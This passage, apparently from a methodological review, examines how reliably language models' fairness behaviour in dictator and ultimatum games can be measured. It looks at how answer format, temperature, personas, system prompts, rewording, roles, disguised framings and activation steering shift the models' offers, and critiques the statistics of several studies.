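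The other variation added a persona to the system prompt. Eight personas changed a single trait, as in "You are a helpful male assistant", and six described an occupation and its tasks. Of the 280 tests of these personas, 35.7% were significant. Occupations had a significant effect more often than the other personas (48.3% against 26.3%). Effects were most often significant for ultimatum responders (51.8%) and least often for contributions to the public good (12.5%).

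The score counts significant tests and doesn't measure how far the answers moved. With 100 answers per condition, a shift of less than 1 point can be significant before correction if a model's answers have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the standard deviation is 22 points, about Llama's average, the shift has to be 6 points. The steadier model can therefore get a higher sensitivity score even if its answers move less. Lin lists significance inflated by low response variance as a common failure in this kind of research.

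For example, GPT-4o's usual rejection threshold, $1, isn't among the 21 options, so it had to give a different answer. A move to $0 or $5 would be a clear statistical difference but a small change in behaviour. Some of the 11 significant results may be small shifts like this and others may be large, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were more sensitive to the answer format than to personas. The evidence is thin, because the difference between 55% for format and 35.7% for personas has a p-value of 0.084, and each of the 20 format tests moves the first figure by 5 points. The format change also both restricted the allowed amounts and displayed them as a list. Asking for any multiple of 5 without listing the options would show which of the two mattered.

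In a separate set of tasks, Wang and colleagues checked whether listing the options made the answers worse as well as different. Each model divided 100 points 25 times, either between two investments or between itself and another player, and the value of a point changed from round to round. The researchers scored the choices for consistency, with 1 meaning that all 25 could come from one fixed set of preferences. When the models shared points with another player, listing the options lowered Qwen's score from 0.994 to 0.916 and Llama's from 0.968 to 0.936. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed no significant change.

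Putting all 25 rounds into one prompt reduced consistency more. Llama's score for sharing points fell from 0.968 to 0.756 and Qwen's from 0.994 to 0.889, while the two larger models stayed above 0.99. Personas had no significant effect on any model's consistency, even though they often changed the answers in the games.

Wang and colleagues recommend free answers wherever possible, and the consistency scores for small models support this. Offers and thresholds have no correct answer to compare with, so the results show only that the two formats can't be treated as interchangeable. If a study measures one model with free answers and another with a list, readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

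### Whether temperature matters for fairness

Researchers have used many different temperatures. Of the 12 published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, three ran OpenAI's models at 0, five at 1 and one at 0.7. Two compared several settings, and one has no reported setting. Wang and colleagues advise keeping the provider's default, or using 1 if there is none, because they saw no significant differences between temperatures. They also recommend fixing the random seed, which makes a study easier to reproduce. But each repeat needs its own recorded seed, because a researcher who reuses one seed will get nearly the same answer each time and may mistake this for reliability.

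The evidence that temperature hardly matters comes from the 25-round tasks, not from the dictator or ultimatum games. Wang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found no significant change in any model's consistency score. But this score doesn't measure generosity. A model that keeps all 100 points in every round scores 1, and so does a model that always makes the two payoffs equal, so the score wouldn't change if a higher temperature turned the first into the second. The two earlier experiments that compared temperatures don't show whether it affects generosity either. One used similar budget tasks, and the other tested whether models understand that a person can hold a false belief.

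Einwiller and colleagues object to using temperature to create variation between simulated people, because it is uncertain whether any setting is neutral.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to fairness in *Outraged AI*. A model was shown one player dividing 30 points with another and could spend up to 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. They ran GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of 1 and describe the results at 0 as similar, but they name only the two DeepSeek models for this check. Those models' outputs were "highly similar" despite some statistically significant differences. Each model made 61,020 decisions in the main experiment, and with samples of that size even trivial differences are significant.

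The similarity makes sense because these models mostly didn't punish equal splits, but punished much more often as soon as the split was 16 to 14. When a model already punishes with a probability near 0 or 1, lowering the temperature changes little. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model that accepts an offer 60% of the time.

The temperature tests from 2026 concern tasks other than dictator and ultimatum games. In several of them, differences between conditions kept the same direction when the temperature changed. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) had groups of GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini agents share a limited resource. Groups of equals sustained the resource at every temperature, and giving one agent more power always made cooperation less stable. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), asking models what they expected from others raised their contributions to a group at all four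 temperatures tested, from 0.3 to 1.0, although the size of the effect varied. Both checks used only five runs per condition.

Individual measurements were less stable:

- *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) estimated traits such as loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. The standard deviation of the estimates was below 15% of their average up to a temperature of 0.7, and rose to between 30% and 45% at 1.0.
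- In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), GPT-4o chose the best available gamble less often as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5. The paper also warns that temperature is not the same instrument across providers, so running every model at 1 doesn't guarantee equal conditions.
- *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.2 in simple card games. A measure of Qwen's beliefs barely moved, from 0.250 to 0.252, but a measure of how often the OLMo model ignored the state of the game fell from 1.00 to 0.00 in one game.

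The second group of results is more relevant here because a fairness profile consists of individual measurements. Until someone repeats the dictator and ultimatum games across temperatures, we can't assume that a profile measured at one temperature holds at others.

### What identical answers can establish

Some recent models give the same answer so consistently that temperature has almost no visible effect. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, picked the more likely letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers across the temperatures he kept. Following the stated probabilities would have meant picking the other letter many times.

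Letting models reason first made their answers even more uniform. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, another open-weight model, chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers but in only 46 when it reasoned. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, two recent commercial models, never chose it. These models repeated one answer even when instructed to vary it, so a hundred identical offers from a similar model would be poor evidence of a strong preference.

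Repeating a question within a single conversation can instead make preferences look unstable. When Foster showed the models their own earlier choices and asked them to choose each letter half of the time, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. Independent choices would switch about 50% of the time. If a researcher asked for ten dictator offers in one conversation, the offers might likewise differ because the model avoided repeating its earlier answers.

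The most direct evidence that repeating a prompt can miss the effect of option order comes from a version of Foster's game in which neither of the row player's two actions had an advantage. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies, and GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in at least 348 of 360. Repeating any one prompt would have suggested a firm preference for whichever action it listed first, even though reversing the list would have reversed the result. Order mattered much less once the payoffs clearly favoured one action, so a dictator's offer may not depend on it as strongly.

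## Rewording the question and changing the system prompt

Researchers can test how much a model's offers depend on the prompt by rewording the question, or by keeping the question and replacing the system prompt. If the offer changes, a profile measured under the first prompt doesn't hold under the second. But unlike a reworded question, which contains no new information, a new system prompt may contain an instruction that the model ought to follow.

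### When the answer should stay the same

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) gives a formal reason why a rewording shouldn't matter. It divides a prompt into x, everything that affects the payoffs, and z, the rest of the presentation. In the ultimatum game, x includes the sum, the possible offers, the roles, and what happens after acceptance or rejection. Whether the proposer is called "Player A" or "Employee 47" belongs to z. Suppose the person judging the model cares only about x, and for each x a single distribution of answers is best for that person. A model that always gives the best distribution must then give the same distribution for any two prompts with the same x. If a model's distributions for two such prompts differ, at least one of them is not the best.

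The argument holds only if there is a single best distribution. If someone is equally happy with a gift of 40 or 50, a model can give 40 under one wording and 50 under another without serving that person any worse. Its offers are still unstable, so a researcher couldn't report either figure as the model's usual gift.

A system prompt can change which offer is best. If a company tells a model to keep as much money as possible in a negotiation and the model's offer falls from 50 to 10, the model has followed its instructions. An instruction to answer in French or avoid bullet points gives no reason to divide the money differently, so the offer should stay at 50. Researchers therefore need to consider what a system prompt says before deciding whether a shift in the offer is evidence of unstable preferences.

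Models respond to instructions about how generous to be. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, play the dictator game under prompts that differed by one word. It gave away 46.4% of the sum under a neutral prompt, 49.1% when described as generous and 22.1% when described as selfish. The drop to 22.1% follows the instruction, so it isn't evidence that the neutral figure is unreliable.

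Models may also follow such an instruction only in part. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), agents with greedy beliefs opened 896 of 899 ultimatum games with a greedy strategy. But they settled for an average of 60% to 64% of the money, less than the 70% or more that the researchers expected of a greedy proposer.

### Eight models and eight system prompts

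In a dictator-game study from November 2025, Einwiller and colleagues at the University of Passau varied both the wording of the question and the system prompt. They wrote ten neutral wordings by hand and tested eight variants each of the system prompt, the amount and the unit, changing one of these three factors at a time. They repeated every wording ten times with each variant, so each model could produce up to 800 replies per factor.

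One system prompt was empty and three were very short, such as "You are an assistant." The other four were long texts said to come from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini products. The researchers took these texts from a collection by the GitHub user LouisShark, so they may differ from what the companies used. The researchers removed variable parts such as the current date.

Most of these long prompts were for different models from the ones tested. The DeepSeek prompt was for R1, a reasoning model, but the researchers tested V3. The Grok and Gemini prompts were for Grok 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the researchers tested Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only the Claude prompt came from the same generation as the model tested, Claude 3 Haiku. The results therefore don't show how the commercial products would divide money.

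A text that circulates online as *DeepSeek-R1 System Prompt* is probably close to the one the researchers used. It names the assistant as DeepSeek-R1 and asks for "helpful, harmless, and detailed responses". It also requires the assistant to comply with Chinese law, stay politically neutral and reason internally before each answer. None of it concerns money or sharing, so if a model gives more under this prompt, the cause isn't an instruction to be generous. The cause might be the new identity, the request to be helpful or the reasoning step, but the study didn't test them separately.

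A model may receive instructions even when the researcher leaves the system prompt empty. The software developer Simon Willison describes a hidden prompt in OpenAI's API, and presumes that it takes precedence over the programmer's own instructions. A provider could change such a prompt without the researcher noticing.

Most of the eight models' offers centred on an equal split, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. When these models didn't split equally, they usually gave away more than half, whereas people in Engel's meta-study gave about 28%. The short system prompts changed little, with Mixtral as the main exception. The long DeepSeek and Grok prompts made several models more generous, but the Claude prompt had no clear effect on any model.

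| Model | How it divided the money | Reported effect of system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | almost always equally | more generous under the DeepSeek prompt |
| Claude 3 Haiku | almost always equally | little or none |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | erratically, often giving away most of it | more generous under the DeepSeek and Grok prompts |
| GPT-4.1 mini | no individual description | more generous under the DeepSeek and Grok prompts |
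| Llama 3 70B | often gave away most of it | contradictory statements |
| Grok 3 mini (beta) | erratically, often giving away most of it | no individual description |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | kept more than half more often than the others | no individual description |
| Mixtral 8x7B | somewhat erratically | some change even under short prompts |

The clearest failure of parallel-forms reliability came from changing the name of the unit. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when it had 10 "BTC" than when it had 10 "Bitcoin", although the two amounts are the same. Its gifts also varied widely with small changes in the wording of the task. Other variants changed the question itself, so they aren't rewordings. Ten kilograms of rice is a different thing to share from ten dollars, and a larger sum may be a reason for a different split.

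### Weaknesses of the Passau study

Einwiller and colleagues present their results mainly as letter-value plots, a refinement of the box plot that helps when most answers are identical. In that case, an ordinary box plot would shrink to a line and could mark up to half of the replies as outliers. But readers can't recover exact averages from letter-value plots. The paper has no reliability coefficient, and it describes shifts as significant without reporting a statistical test.

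The researchers could have calculated a reliability coefficient, because eight models answered ten wordings ten times each, which is the layout the formula given earlier requires. They could also have compared system prompts within each wording, which would have cancelled out the differences between wordings. For example, if one wording produced gifts of 50 under the default prompt and 60 under the DeepSeek prompt, and another produced 40 and 50, the effect of changing the system prompt would be 10 points in both cases.

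The text also contradicts itself about Llama. It lists Llama among the models that became markedly more generous under the DeepSeek and Grok prompts, but later in the same paragraph it says that Llama's splits did not change significantly across system prompts. Similarly, the paper reports that DeepSeek-V3 shifted markedly under the DeepSeek prompt, but also that it deviated very little from an equal split in any setting. Perhaps one statement describes a median that stayed at 50 and the other describes a minority of replies that became more generous. The paper has no table of averages that would settle this. The researchers have released their code, so others could repeat the test while the same model versions remain available.

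Letting each model classify its own replies adds another uncertainty. The task refers to a division "between you and a participant", and an assistant may well address its answer to the user, as in "You get $3 and the participant gets $7." The classifier could then assign the $3 to the wrong party. Swapping the two amounts makes no difference to an equal split, but it turns a gift of 70% into one of 30%. The finding that most models centre on 50% is therefore fairly safe from this error, but the reports of unusual generosity are less so. Using the same independent classifier for every model, and checking a sample by hand, would have shown how often the amounts were swapped.

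Discarding refusals can create an apparent effect of the system prompt. Suppose a model gives 50 under five wordings and 70 under the other five, for an average of 60. If a new system prompt makes it refuse the first five, the average rises to 70, even though it still gives 70 under the other five. This is plausible because long product prompts often contain rules about what to refuse. Comparing only the wordings that the model answered under both system prompts would remove the problem.

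These weaknesses cast more doubt on the size of the shifts than on the broad pattern. Classification errors alone are unlikely to explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash moved a great deal and Claude 3 Haiku hardly moved. But the paper can't support a claim as specific as "the DeepSeek prompt raises GPT-4.1 mini's gifts by 10 points".

### Using one wording to predict another

Averaging over ten wordings gives a better estimate of a model's typical gift, but a user sends only one wording. Dong and colleagues tested whether behaviour under some wordings predicts behaviour under another. They used seven economic tasks, including the dictator and ultimatum games, and rewrote each one many times without changing the payoffs. They fitted a simple rule to some of the versions to predict the model's choices from the payoffs, then applied it to a version they had left out. For comparison, they fitted the same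 kind of rule directly to that version.

Suppose a model gives away 50% of the pool under nine wordings and 40% under the tenth. A rule fitted to the first nine predicts 50% for the tenth and misses by 10 percentage points, while a rule fitted to the tenth has no error. If wording made no difference, both rules would do equally well. The comparison is valid only if all the wordings use the same mix of payoffs, because otherwise a rule could fail due to the change in payoffs.

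Rules fitted to some versions often predicted worse than rules fitted to the target version. The five models were GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1, none of which is a leading model now. Letting a model reason before answering improved the predictions on average, but not always. DeepSeek-R1, the only model trained specifically to reason, did better than the others.

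This study mainly measures the total variation distance between the two rules' results, where each result pairs the predicted choice with the actual one. This distance is an upper limit on how much the rules can differ on any score from 0 to 1. The findings are good evidence that wording matters in tasks of this kind, but they can't be converted into points of the offer.

### Country preferences and judgements about allocations

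Two studies from 2026 compare changes in wording with changes in the task or question. Neither uses a bargaining game, so they can show what to look for but don't provide figures for offers or rejection thresholds.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on six traits, such as which had the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. They asked the question either alone or within a task, which was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They call this the deployment context. They repeated each comparison 20 times per context. They also tested paraphrases and temperatures from 0 to 1 on Llama-3.3-70B. Each test in the table checks whether the model's choices for one trait differed between two conditions.

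| What changed | Tests | Significant at the 5% level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 150 | 8 (5%) | 7.5 |
| Wording | 30 | 3 (10%) | 1.5 |
| Deployment context | 60 | 22 (37%) | 3 |

The result for wording is compatible with no effect. If wording made no difference and the tests were independent, three or more of the 30 would still be significant about 19% of the time. But Trhlik and colleagues tested paraphrases on only one model, and Gemini's reaction to "BTC" suggests that another model might be more sensitive. For context, 22 of 60 tests were significant, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Context also affected models other than Llama-3.3-70B. Its effect was significant in 25% of tests for Llama-3.1-8B and in 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive of the five.

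Deployment context, such as a request for a Reddit post, falls somewhere between a paraphrase and an instruction. It doesn't instruct the model to prefer a different country, but the model may choose the one it expects Reddit's readers, or the user, to want. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected. Asking the question alone wasn't a neutral baseline, because all five models then ranked the richer countries of the Global North higher than they did on average across contexts. Likewise, "You are a helpful assistant." may be one of many possible contexts for the dictator game rather than a neutral baseline.

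In a second experiment, which is closer to measuring a threshold, the models compared 50 outcomes, including sums of money, deaths averted and animals saved. Their rankings changed little between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But a model's exchange rate between money and human life typically differed by a factor of 1.89 between the contexts where it was highest and lowest. A rejection threshold is also an exchange rate, between money and fairness. A model could rank equal splits above unequal ones in every context and still have a threshold of 20 in one and 35 in another.

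In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied judgements about a finished allocation. Each model played one of four pirates dividing ten items, was told what its own items were worth to it, and usually had to say whether it found its share acceptable. Approval fell when the question used "fair" instead of "acceptable", and also when it referred to the whole "allocation" instead of the model's "share".

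The prompts differ by only one word, but that word changes the meaning of the question. Someone can accept 30 out of 100 and still call the offer unfair, so it is reasonable to approve less often when the word is "fair", and Han and colleagues note that people show a similar sensitivity. In the ultimatum game, the lowest offer a model calls fair may therefore be higher than its rejection threshold, even if both are perfectly stable.

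Asking whether the model wanted to keep its share or swap it for another pirate's had a larger effect. If keeping the share counts as approval, the approval rate fell from 73% to 31% among people and from 63% to 26% for Phi-4-14B, a small Microsoft model, but rose from 25% to 46% for DeepSeek-R1. The written reasoning of three models suggests why. When considering a swap, they mostly reasoned about their own gain, unless nobody had a share they preferred. When judging whether a share was acceptable, they more often compared it with an equal share or with what the others had received. Han and colleagues conclude that the two questions involve different decisions.

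Changing "acceptable" to "fair" affected advanced reasoning models less, but this may be because they had less room to become stricter. When asked whether their share was acceptable, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra approved only 25% to 30% of allocations, while the other four models approved 42% to 63%. The reasoning models' smaller change therefore isn't good evidence that they are more reliable.

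## Changing the model's role and the description of the task

A prompt can also change the model's role and the description of the task. The model may divide its own money, play a character called Player A or advise someone else, and the same division can be presented as a game or as a sale of foreign currency. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change on ten open-weight models in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper. The models came out in 2024 and 2025, and none is a leading model now.

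### Three roles in one game

The study used an unusual version of the dictator game, in which the recipient can reject the offer but the divider then keeps the whole sum. A divider who cares only about money therefore still offers 0.

Each model received three versions of the game. In the first-person version, the user says that a sum "must be divided between us" and asks the model what share it will offer "to me". In the third-person version, the prompt describes Player A and Player B and tells the model that it is Player A. The adviser version uses the same description but asks the model to help Player A choose.

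The researchers also varied the size of the sum and whether the model had to give a reason. They collected about 120 answers per model, or roughly 40 per role if they divided them evenly, and fitted a linear regression to each model's answers:

offer = b₀ + b₁ × role + b₂ × size of the sum + b₃ × reason requested + error

The adviser role is the baseline, so the intercept b₀ is the adviser's offer when the model gives no reason, and b₁ is the amount each other role adds. For Mistral Small 3.1, a mid-sized model from the French company Mistral, the intercept is 0.008. The first-person role adds 0.151 and the Player A role adds 0.429, so the estimated offers are 0.8%, 15.9% and 43.7%. The standard errors are about 1.5 percentage points, far too small for chance to explain these gaps. Asking for a reason adds 6.4 points, and the size of the sum makes no meaningful difference. Together these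 variables explain about 89% of the variation in the model's offers.

The same sums for the other models give the following estimated offers, as percentages of the pool.

| Model | Adviser | First person | Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 16 | 44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 20 | 2 |
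| Phi 4 | 52 | 54 | 45 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 36 | 44 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 34 | 47 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 51 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the dictator game, Gemma 3 offered nothing in any role, while OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, always offered about half. Both were stable, but a second game suggests that they may be stable for different reasons. In this "pie game", the divider makes two shares and the recipient picks one. The recipient will take the larger share, so a selfish divider should make them equal. Gemma 3 offered about half in this game, so its answers depended on the rules. OLMo 2 also offered about half. It may favour equality, or it may answer 0.5 to any question of this type.

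The jump from 1% to 44% overstates the effect of the role on Mistral Small 3.1. Unlike the other prompts, the adviser prompt reminds the model that Player A's objective is "to get the highest possible number of points", so a model that recommends an offer of 0 is following an instruction.

The model's offers differed by 28 points between the first-person and Player A prompts, even though neither states an objective. But the money goes to the user in the first-person prompt and to the fictional Player B in the other. Cook and colleagues suspected that training models to please users would make the models more generous. Yet Mistral Small 3.1 gave the user much less than it gave Player B, while Llama 4 Maverick did the opposite. Each role also had only one basic wording, so the regression can't separate the effect of the role from that of its wording. To isolate the role, a researcher would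 have to vary the role, the recipient and the stated objective independently, with several wordings of each.

Some models may also have misinterpreted the rejection rule. Phi 4's explanation for an offer of 40% was that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Gemma 3's explanation for a minimal offer was that the other player would probably accept "something rather than nothing". Both reasons make sense in the ultimatum game but not here, where a rejection leaves the divider with everything. A model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer, but some of these offers may have been made partly to avoid rejection, a motive the dictator game is supposed to remove.

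### Why a small change in the weight can flip the offer

Cook and colleagues converted the offers into inequality-aversion parameters with the Fehr–Schmidt function, in which β is the weight on having more than the other player and α the weight on having less. If the pool is 1 and the dictator offers a share *p* of up to one half, the dictator is ahead by 1 − 2p, so the utility is

U(p) = (1 − p) − β(1 − 2p) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)p

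This is a straight line. If β is below 0.5, it slopes down and the best offer is 0. If β is above 0.5, it slopes up until the split is equal, so the best offer is half. Offers above half are never best, because the dictator gives up more money and ends up with less than the recipient. If β is exactly 0.5, the line is flat and every offer from 0 to half is equally good.

Suppose the pool is $100. With β = 0.49, keeping everything has a utility of 100 − 49 = 51 and an equal split has a utility of 50, so the dictator keeps everything. With β = 0.51, keeping everything has a utility of only 49, so the dictator gives away $50. A change of 0.02 in the weight therefore changes the offer by half of the pool. A model with a weight close to 0.5 could make very unstable offers even though its attitude to inequality hardly changed. Conversely, a model that always gives half could have a weight of 0.6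 or 6, and a change from one to the other would not affect its offers.

Observed answers don't all fall at 0 or one half, so Cook and colleagues added random noise. They allowed offers in steps of 10 percentage points and converted utilities into probabilities with the same formula that converts a model's token scores, using a noise parameter λ in place of the temperature. They then found the α, β and λ that made the observed answers most likely. For Mistral Small 3.1, β is about 1.53, α about 2.09 and λ about 0.29, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

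With these values, the formula predicts an average offer of 43%, with about 1% of offers at zero. That fits the model's answers as Player A but not its answers as adviser, which were close to zero. If the three roles count equally, the regression implies an average offer between 20% and 27%, depending on whether the model had to give a reason. Cook and colleagues don't state which answers they used for the estimate.

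No single set of weights can describe answers that cluster at both 0 and an equal split, because the predicted probabilities can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay level between those two offers. If half of a language model's answers were 0 and half were 50, the best-fitting β would be 0.5, which makes offers of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 equally likely. Two thirds of the predicted offers would then be from 10 to 40, where the language model made none. If the role determines which cluster an answer belongs to, each role needs its own estimate.

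The equations also don't allow separate estimates of α, β and λ, because the predicted probabilities depend only on two slopes, which measure how steeply utility falls on each side of an equal split relative to the noise. The slopes are (2β − 1)/λ for lower offers and (1 + 2α)/λ for higher ones. For Mistral Small 3.1, a β of 0.85, an α of 0.38 and a λ of 0.1 predict practically the same offers as the published values. Unless the researchers fixed one of the parameters without reporting it, the data can show whether β is above 0.5 but not how far above.

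### Checking the human benchmark

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model they have estimates for, except Llama 4 Maverick, is notably more averse to inequality than people are. They have no estimate for Gemma 3 because its answers didn't vary. Their human figures come from *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), which combined 85 estimates from 26 articles and found an average of 0.426 for aversion to having less than others and 0.290 for aversion to having more.

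The Federal Reserve paper swaps the usual symbols, so its α is the weight on having more. But the human value it reports for α, −0.86 in logarithms or about 0.42, is the human average for having less. The correct comparison would be 0.290, whose logarithm is −1.24. The paper's human value for its other weight, −0.71 or about 0.49, matches neither average, nor does it match the averages of 0.467 and 0.331 in a later version of the meta-analysis, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022).

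Correcting the first mistake widens the gap between models and people, since 0.29 is further than 0.42 from the models' estimates. A model that consistently gives half must have a β of at least 0.5, which is above the human average. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the equations don't determine the models' weights.

### Presenting the division as a trade

A model that recognises the dictator game may repeat what it has read about the game. To make this less likely, Cook and colleagues disguised the game as an ordinary transaction, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, the user has Japanese yen that a currency service would exchange for, say, $500. An acquaintance wants to buy the yen, and the user can offer a discount of *p*. If the acquaintance accepts, the user receives (1 − p) × $500. If not, the user exchanges the yen for $500. The discount is worth p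 × $500 to the acquaintance, so the payoffs match those of the dictator game.

In other versions, a landlord can lower a tenant's rent, or a trader can sell a currency position to an institution at a discount. The table shows the estimated offers or discounts, in per cent, when the model didn't have to give a reason. The adviser role is the closest comparison for the yen sale because the user asks the model what to choose.

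| Model | Adviser in the dictator game | Yen sale | Rent reduction, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 39 | 22 and 6 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 53 | 16 and 6 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 16 | 23 and 23 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 13 | 26 and 28 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 and 12 |

Cook and colleagues write that the disguises generally moved models towards keeping everything. The two Llama 4 models' offers did fall to zero in the yen sale and the trader version, but some other results in the table don't fit this summary. Phi 4's offer didn't fall in the yen sale, and Gemma 3, which never gave anything as dictator, became more generous when the decision was about rent.

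The wording of the disguise also affected the offers. In another version of the currency exchange, labelled "first-person" in the paper, OLMo 2 offered 15% instead of 39%. Phi 4 Reasoning offered 31%, about the same as in the undisguised game. Asking for a reason lowered OLMo 2's discount in the original yen sale from 39% to 17%, although the same request had not changed its offers as dictator. Replacing the acquaintance with a best friend changed each model's discount by at most about 2 points.

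In the trader version, Gemma 3 again offered nothing. The other models' offers are harder to summarise because the regression uses the logarithm of the position's value. Its intercepts therefore describe a position worth $1, while the paper's examples are worth $100,000 or more. The intercept for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus is −7%, which isn't a possible offer.

The disguised prompts have the same payoffs as the dictator game, but the disguise may still change what a fair person would do. Money that "must be divided between us" seems to belong partly to both players, whereas the yen belong to the user. Someone could share a windfall equally and sell currency at the market price without being inconsistent. A professional trader has even less reason to give an institution a discount. In one rent prompt, the model predicts how much the landlord will reduce the rent rather than making a choice. Lower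 offers under these disguises are therefore weaker evidence of unreliability than, for example, a change caused by renaming Player A.

Cook and colleagues instead suggest, based on the models' written reasoning, that the disguises work partly by drawing the models' attention away from the academic literature on dictator and ultimatum games. They also acknowledge that the disguises increase the social distance between the two parties, which makes people less generous too. A researcher could separate the effect of recognizing the game from the effect of ownership with a story about two colleagues who find an envelope of cash, which avoids the language of games but keeps the shared claim to the money.

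### Adding personas

Cook and colleagues took 60 personas from a collection of fictional Americans published by NVIDIA. They put each persona in the system prompt or the user's message, varied the instruction to adopt it, and collected about 25,000 answers per model. A regression on the persona and its position in the prompt explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but 1% to 6% for the six other models in the comparison. Moving the persona between the system prompt and the user's message changed Gemma 3's average offer by about 18 points.

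These percentages measure how much the choice of persona affects a model's offers, not the effect of adding a persona. If every persona raised a model's offer from 0 to 40, the choice of persona would explain none of the variation, even though adding a persona had changed the offer. Adding a persona did raise Gemma 3's offers, which were always 0 in the first-person game without one. For the other models, the low percentages show only that offers differed little from one persona to another.

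A persona can also change the explanation more than the offer. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% and justified the offer by citing "professional values" and the balance between fairness and power.

*Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) tested personas and framings together. The ten models were GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and several sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3, all of which are now old. Each model played 10,000 rounds of a dictator game as a character. For every round, Ma randomly drew the character's age, gender, education, income, Myers–Briggs personality type (one of 16) and other traits, as well as a sampling temperature between 0 and 1. The other player was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the character would meet afterwards.

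Both players started with the same amount, and the dictator received an extra stake of $10 to $100. In "give" rounds, the dictator could pass on any part of the stake. In "take" rounds, the dictator could also take money from the other player. Giving away half the stake left both players with equal amounts.

Most models' gifts clustered at zero and at half of the stake. People often choose these amounts too, but in Engel's meta-study 36% gave nothing and 17% gave half, so almost half gave a different amount.

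Framing had fairly consistent effects. According to the tables in Ma's preprint (2024), models gave more to a stranger they would meet later in eight of ten cases, and more to a friend in six. The option to take money lowered the average transfer in seven. These shifts are in the same direction as those found in people, and they make sense because a friend is a different recipient and taking is a different option. Personality had less consistent effects. Describing the character as introverted lowered the gifts of five models but raised those of Llama 3.1 70B.

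None of the character's traits had a significant effect on GPT-4o's gifts. Ma counts this as a failure to imitate people, whose giving varies with some of these traits, but it is also evidence that the model's offers are stable. The result is fairly informative because GPT-4o produced 9,561 usable answers. If they all fell between 0 and 50% of the stake, their standard deviation could be at most 25 percentage points, and the difference between two equally sized groups would have a standard error of at most about half a point. The study would therefore very likely have detected an effect of several points.

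Two features of the analysis weaken this conclusion. Ma's regressions control for the words the models used to explain their choices. If a persona changes both the explanation and the gift, controlling for the explanation can hide some of the persona's effect. Ma also kept only the rounds in which the model calculated the final payoffs correctly. That was 96% of rounds for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, but only 30% for Phi-3 14B and 5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A gift of zero needs less arithmetic than most other gifts, so the remaining answers from the weaker models may contain too many zeros.

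Ma also tested temperature in the dictator game, and its effect depended on the model. At higher temperatures, the two smaller Llama models gave more and Phi-3 14B gave less. Temperature had no significant effect on the other seven models.

### Steering the model from inside

Cook and colleagues also changed the models' internal activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent", each followed by the trader version of the game. They computed a control vector from the difference between the activations for the two prompts, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model answered. Positive multiples pushed the model towards self-interest and negative ones towards fairness.

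The paper plots results from about 100 answers at each steering strength for Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. In the dictator game, positive steering moved offers towards 0 and negative steering moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 moved towards equal splits, but only at extreme strengths. In the trader version, the shifts were mostly slight. The paper doesn't give average offers alongside the curves, so the shifts can't be compared in points with the effects of role or wording.

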